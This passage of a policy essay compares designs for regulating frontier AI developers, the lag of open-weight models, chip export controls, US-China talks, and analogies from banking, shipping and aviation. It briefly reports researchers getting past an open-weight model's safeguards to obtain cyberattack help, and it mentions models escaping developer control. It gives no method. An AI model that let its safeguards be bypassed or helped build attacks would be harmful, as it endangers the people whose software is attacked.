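The company frameworks that SB 53 makes enforceable can change quickly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy went from version 3.0 in February 2026 to version 3.4 in July, faster than legislatures usually amend laws. Amodei considers this flexibility an important advantage of voluntary frameworks over legislation.

But a company can use the same flexibility to weaken its promises, as Anthropic did in February when it dropped its pledge to pause. This design also treats competitors least equally, because a developer that promises more risks more penalties. That gives every company a reason to promise less. A legal minimum for all frameworks would reduce this problem, although the minimum would also need updating.

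### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed that governments license private companies to regulate AI developers. The government would set the required outcomes, such as a maximum level of risk, and every developer would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways to achieve those outcomes, and they could change their methods as fast as the technology changed. The government would supervise them and withdraw the licences of those that failed.

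Amodei's June proposal allowed for a system like this as one way to organise outside testing. In September, Lehane endorsed a related California bill, SB 813 on independent assessors, which the legislature had already passed.

The government would struggle to tell a good private regulator from a bad one. Suppose developers under a strict regulator have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those under a lenient one have a 3% chance. After five years, the strict regulator has a 95% chance of a spotless record, and the lenient one 86%. Officials would most likely see no difference between them, but developers would know which was cheaper and quicker. Credit rating agencies had a similar incentive to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks that paid them to rate mortgage securities could take their business elsewhere.

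Competitors would also follow different rules by design. A developer with a strict regulator could lose business to one with a lenient regulator, so the industry's effective standard would be that of the most lenient regulator that kept its licence. The government could limit this by running its own surprise tests on some of each regulator's clients, but it would then need much of the expertise that the private regulators were supposed to provide.

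### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator can spot dangers that no rule mentions, even before the model is on sale. Evaluators therefore help when rules lag behind the technology, whichever of the other designs a government chooses. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, the AI Office invited experts to a January workshop on what qualifications evaluators need, how long they should stay and when a developer may redact or delay their reports. The AI Office is still asking these questions, so the EU is probably some way from requiring evaluators.

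An evaluator's judgement is binding only if a law attaches consequences to it. If two evaluators then disagreed about the same practice, the company with the stricter evaluator would have to wait while its rival went ahead. Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait would avoid some of this problem because a fixed period needs little interpretation, but someone would still have to decide which new models were capable enough to trigger it.

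Moving evaluators from company to company would make their judgements more consistent. The AI Office lists rotation as a possible way to keep evaluators independent, and those who had worked inside several developers could also compare the companies. But developers might fear for their trade secrets, as oil executives did with nuclear-style inspections.

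## Developers outside the regime

A national rule equalises costs only among the firms it covers. An American law could treat Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind identically and still leave all three exposed to competition from Moonshot or Zhipu AI, Chinese developers that publish their models' weights. In the three-firm example above, the two regulated firms preferred no rule once they lost more than five points of market share to the outsider. How much they would lose depends largely on how far the outsider's models lag behind theirs.

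### How long the lead is

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high as a given open-weight model on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By this measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

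The figure depends partly on when it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The gap at release is steadier. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, which suggests that open-model developers have kept pace for two years without narrowing the gap much.

Closed models have a longer lead in cybersecurity. Barry reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier (*Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*). The UK's AI Security Institute tested two earlier open models and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The two results come from different tests, so they don't show whether the gap has since widened.

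All these figures compare publicly available models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the leading labs are probably further ahead in research than in products.

### What a delay costs

Customers pay more for a closed model because it is better. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot charges half what Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5. If a rule delayed Anthropic's next model by three months while Moonshot released its own on time, many customers would have little reason to keep paying double.

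Amodei's proposed wait would not block sales, but Gould and Bostock estimate the total delay at four months, which is longer than the three-month gap that Raschka measured. The delay would build up over several generations of models, so the lead would shrink gradually if the Chinese developers kept their present speed.

Sacks expects them to do so, and concludes that America can't risk queues for testing. Amodei thinks the lead leaves time for precautions, and he has long supported chip export controls, which would help preserve it. A three-month lead is long enough for a six-week test, but not for the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September, unless slowing the leaders also slows everyone else.

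### Why open weights escape a rule on release

A regulator can make a developer switch off a closed model, but once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can recall it or stop them from removing its safeguards. An American law could stop Amazon from publishing a dangerous successor to Ergo, but it couldn't stop Zhipu, a Chinese developer, from publishing a dangerous model of its own.

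GLM-5.3 is the best test so far of what this means for a careful company. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at building cyberattacks for a general release. It gave the model only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. By September, GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks without human help, and anyone could download it. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but the techniques never worked on Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Zhipu, but others have found similar problems. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that an earlier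 version, GLM-5.2, refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI.

Anthropic's restraint therefore gave defenders about five months to repair software. That time was useful because the repairs last, but attackers can study them too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

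An American ban on using Chinese models would protect American developers' sales to law-abiding customers such as banks and hospitals, but it would do almost nothing to stop criminals from using those models. A government can therefore remove much of the competitive cost of safety at home while leaving the danger of criminal misuse almost unchanged.

Developers of open models can take some precautions that still work after a model is downloaded, such as Moonshot's reduction of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. A skilled user could train the ability back in, but that takes effort and data, and most users will never try.

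### Do the followers depend on the leaders?

Slowing American companies may also slow Chinese ones, which train partly on the outputs of American models and use algorithms that American researchers discovered. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely.

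Four to eight months' worth of progress in a year is one-third to two-thirds of the present speed. On those figures, a four-month halt in the United States would reduce the US lead by 1.3 to 2.7 months.

The whole argument rests on the project's estimate of a year, but the project gives no calculation for it. *America First*, an essay that makes the same case, admits that the case is speculative and suggests measuring what share of each foreign release derives from American models. Nobody seems to have published such a measurement. Some evidence points the other way. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, Artificial Analysis scored it above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and below only Opus 5.5. Copying alone doesn't easily explain how a follower outscored three of the four models it might have copied. However, the margin was two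 points, and Raschka used a different index.

The risk of theft strengthens the case for slowing down. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep out a foreign intelligence service. If so, China may steal a much more capable model soon after a company races to build it, and the company could end up with a larger lead by spending that time on security instead.

The project would also let the United States speed up again if China were about to overtake it. A law could include such a condition, but officials would need a trustworthy measure of the gap. Developers that wanted release from the rule would have an incentive to exaggerate how well their Chinese rivals were doing.

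### Chip export controls

Chinese developers need advanced chips, and the best ones still come from American companies such as Nvidia. The United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022, though not consistently. In the six months before the Beijing summit of May 2026, it eased controls on some chips, including Nvidia's H200, while keeping strict limits on the most advanced (DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*).

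Chinese companies had also rented chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

If the rule made Chinese developers release models less often, the gap would grow between releases. Suppose Moonshot still launched each model 64 days behind the leaders but took a year to release the next one, and no other open developer overtook it. Six months after a launch, its model would be about 250 days behind by Raschka's method, and after a year about 430. Other Chinese developers might have more chips and release sooner, which would keep the gap smaller.

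The controls also have drawbacks for safety. They give China a strong reason to make its own chips, and once it can, the United States will lose its main leverage over Chinese developers. They also strain the talks. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said the new restrictions would test the improvement in relations between the two countries.

### What China requires of its own developers

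China already has something like licensing for some AI products. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company that wants to offer the Chinese public a service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. A 2024 technical standard sets pass marks, which no American state's law does. For example, a model should refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions.

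Most of the forbidden content is political, discriminatory or commercially illegal. The standard does not cover whether a model can plan a cyberattack or escape its developer's control, and the Measures do not apply to models that a company uses only for research or offers only to foreigners. So Moonshot and Zhipu pay for compliance, but mostly for precautions that do little against the catastrophes American developers want to prevent, which makes it less surprising that GLM-5.2 will help with hacking.

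Chinese authorities already examine AI models before launch, so a rule on catastrophic risks could build on that process. They could add a test for biological weapons risks more easily than the US government could create an agency to run one.

### The talks of late 2026

The two governments have started to discuss AI safety, but nothing they have agreed so far binds a developer. Talks in Geneva in 2024 failed partly because the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted an end to export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

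In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at the White House to hold a regular dialogue and set up a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. The two official statements are almost identical, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

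When the leaders met again in Shenzhen later that month, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

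Exchanging testing methods is the most useful of these steps for a common rule, because two countries can't hold their developers to the same standard until they agree on how to measure a model. An incident channel helps mainly after something has gone wrong. China's request for cooperation is awkward for Sacks's argument, since he expects China to exploit American caution, although Xi has an obvious interest in slowing a rival that is ahead.

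### Banks

Three older industries faced foreign competitors under weaker rules. Banking is the closest parallel to the developers' argument, because its regulators openly wanted to remove a competitive disadvantage.

A bank's capital is the money its owners stand to lose before depositors do. More capital makes a bank safer but reduces the return on each dollar its owners invest. In the 1980s, American regulators wanted their banks to hold more capital, and the banks complained that Japanese competitors with less could lend more cheaply. In January 1987, the United States and Britain announced a joint standard that they might also apply to foreign banks in New York and London. This gave Japan and the other main banking countries good reason to join the negotiations.

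In July 1988 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which brought together supervisors from 12 countries, agreed that by the end of 1992 international banks would have to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, adjusted for risk. A bank needed $8 of capital for every $100 it lent to a company and $4 for every $100 of home loans. One of the accord's two stated aims was to reduce competitive inequality among international banks.

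The accord was not a treaty, but more than 100 countries eventually adopted it. In its 1999 review, the committee found that the average ratio at large banks in the main countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, though it could not determine how much of the rise the accord had caused.

The 1988 Basel Accord was less successful at equalising competition between banks in different countries. Each country wrote the standard into its own rules, and Japan let its banks count 45% of the unrealised gains on their shares as capital. John Wagster found in *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996) that Japanese banks' shareholders gained about 32% over the events leading to the accord. They should have lost if the accord was removing their banks' advantage. The crude risk categories also let a bank move into riskier loans without holding more capital. An AI standard that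 let each government define a "frontier model" or choose its own tests would give governments a similar opening to favour their own developers.

### Ships

The nearest equivalent to an AI developer moving abroad to avoid a law is a shipowner using a "flag of convenience". A ship is subject to the safety rules of the country whose flag it flies, and its owner can choose the flag. Countries such as Liberia and Panama attracted foreign owners with low fees and, in some cases, lax enforcement.

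In March 1978 the tanker *Amoco Cadiz*, which flew the Liberian flag, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, 14 European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum on port inspections. Their inspectors board foreign ships, check them against international treaties and detain dangerous ones until the owner has made repairs. The treaties bar port officials from giving more favourable treatment to ships from countries that haven't joined, so an owner gains nothing in those ports by choosing such a flag.

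Pierre Cariou and colleagues found in *On the Effectiveness of Port State Control Inspections* (2008), a study of Swedish inspection reports, that an inspection reduced the faults reported at a ship's next inspection by 63%. The Paris group publishes each flag's record, and ships under flags with good records face fewer inspections. Liberia is now on the group's list of good performers, which suggests that a country can keep attracting foreign shipowners without lax enforcement.

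European and American regulators would find it hard to reach a Chinese developer that sells nothing in either market. Many old tankers that carry sanctioned Russian oil are similarly hard to reach because they avoid Western ports, where they could be inspected, and Western insurers.

### Aircraft

The 1944 Chicago Convention requires each member country to recognise another's airworthiness certificates if the standards behind them meet an agreed minimum. This saves an airline from having its planes certified again wherever they land. A country can still refuse foreign airlines it considers unsafe.

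Since 1992 the FAA has judged whether foreign governments supervise their airlines properly. When it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States, but American airlines could still add flights to Mexico. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained the top rating in September 2023. The penalty worked partly because it gave business to competitors, so the Mexican airlines wanted their own government to supervise them more strictly.

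Market access also matters to the Chinese manufacturer of the C919, a rival to the 737 and the A320neo. China certified the plane in 2022, but the manufacturer needs approval from the EU's aviation agency to sell it to European airlines. In 2025 the agency's head expected the approval process to take three to six years, and the manufacturer kept cooperating with the agency.

Recognising foreign approvals spreads mistakes as well as good standards. Other countries relied heavily on the FAA's certification of the 737 MAX, so the FAA's failure to understand MCAS affected their approvals too. An AI regulator that recognised foreign test results would need the right and the staff to repeat the tests.

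### What made outsiders comply

| Industry | What an outsider stood to lose | What officials could check |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | Business in New York and London | Accounts, with home supervisors' help |
| Ships | Time and cargo while in detention | The ship itself |
| Aircraft | Routes and sales abroad | The aircraft, its design and the home regulator |

In all three industries, a few large markets set the terms for everyone who wanted access to them. The EU's AI Act already tries this approach by binding every provider on the EU market. It should work on a Chinese company that sells access to its model to European businesses. It works less well on models offered as free downloads, and China's home market is large enough to support several developers that never sell abroad.

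The British and American governments could test GLM models without Zhipu's permission because anyone can download them. But they could do so only after release, when nobody can recall a model, whereas a port inspector can stop a ship from leaving. The tests also wouldn't reveal any stronger model that the developer is using internally.

None of the three industries had an equivalent of the advanced AI chip, an input that outsiders needed and could get from only a few suppliers. The United States could offer China chips in return for inspections and safety commitments. The Carnegie Endowment rejects any such exchange, and there is a clear risk that China could keep the chips after dropping the commitments. But a country that refuses to sell chips under any conditions cannot use them as an incentive. Altman's plan for an international forum would instead offer access to American models and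 markets as the reward.

### Checking a training run

A binding agreement with China would need some way to detect a secret training run. Power use could reveal a large one. Based on the earlier figure for an Nvidia H100 chip, a run of 10^27 operations would keep 100,000 chips busy for about nine and a half months. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, the chips would draw 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites or an electricity company.

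Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model parameters they hold in memory. Inspectors would later collect the records from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that they matched a training run it had declared. If a secret run used 1% of a country's chips, and each of those chips held a record of the run, a sample of 300 chips would include at least one that was used in the run 95% of the time (1 − 0.99^300).

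This only works for chips that inspectors know about. The AI Futures Project calls the rest "dark compute" and wants governments to limit it before large stocks build up. Smuggling makes that harder, and so do more efficient training methods. At the rate of improvement Epoch AI estimates, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today may need 10,000 in a little over two years.

Some rules would be much harder to check than others. Inspectors could check compliance with a limit on the size of training runs mostly by watching hardware. To enforce Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait in China, they would have to know which model Chinese researchers were using and for what. That would probably require embedded evaluators in both countries' laboratories, which neither government seems close to allowing.

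The AI Futures Project suggests devices that monitor the traffic between chips, and refitting data centres so they can run models but not train them. It wants work on these tools to begin now, because governments may decide they need an agreement before the tools to verify it exist. In that case, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while, which would be fairly easy to verify but extremely expensive.
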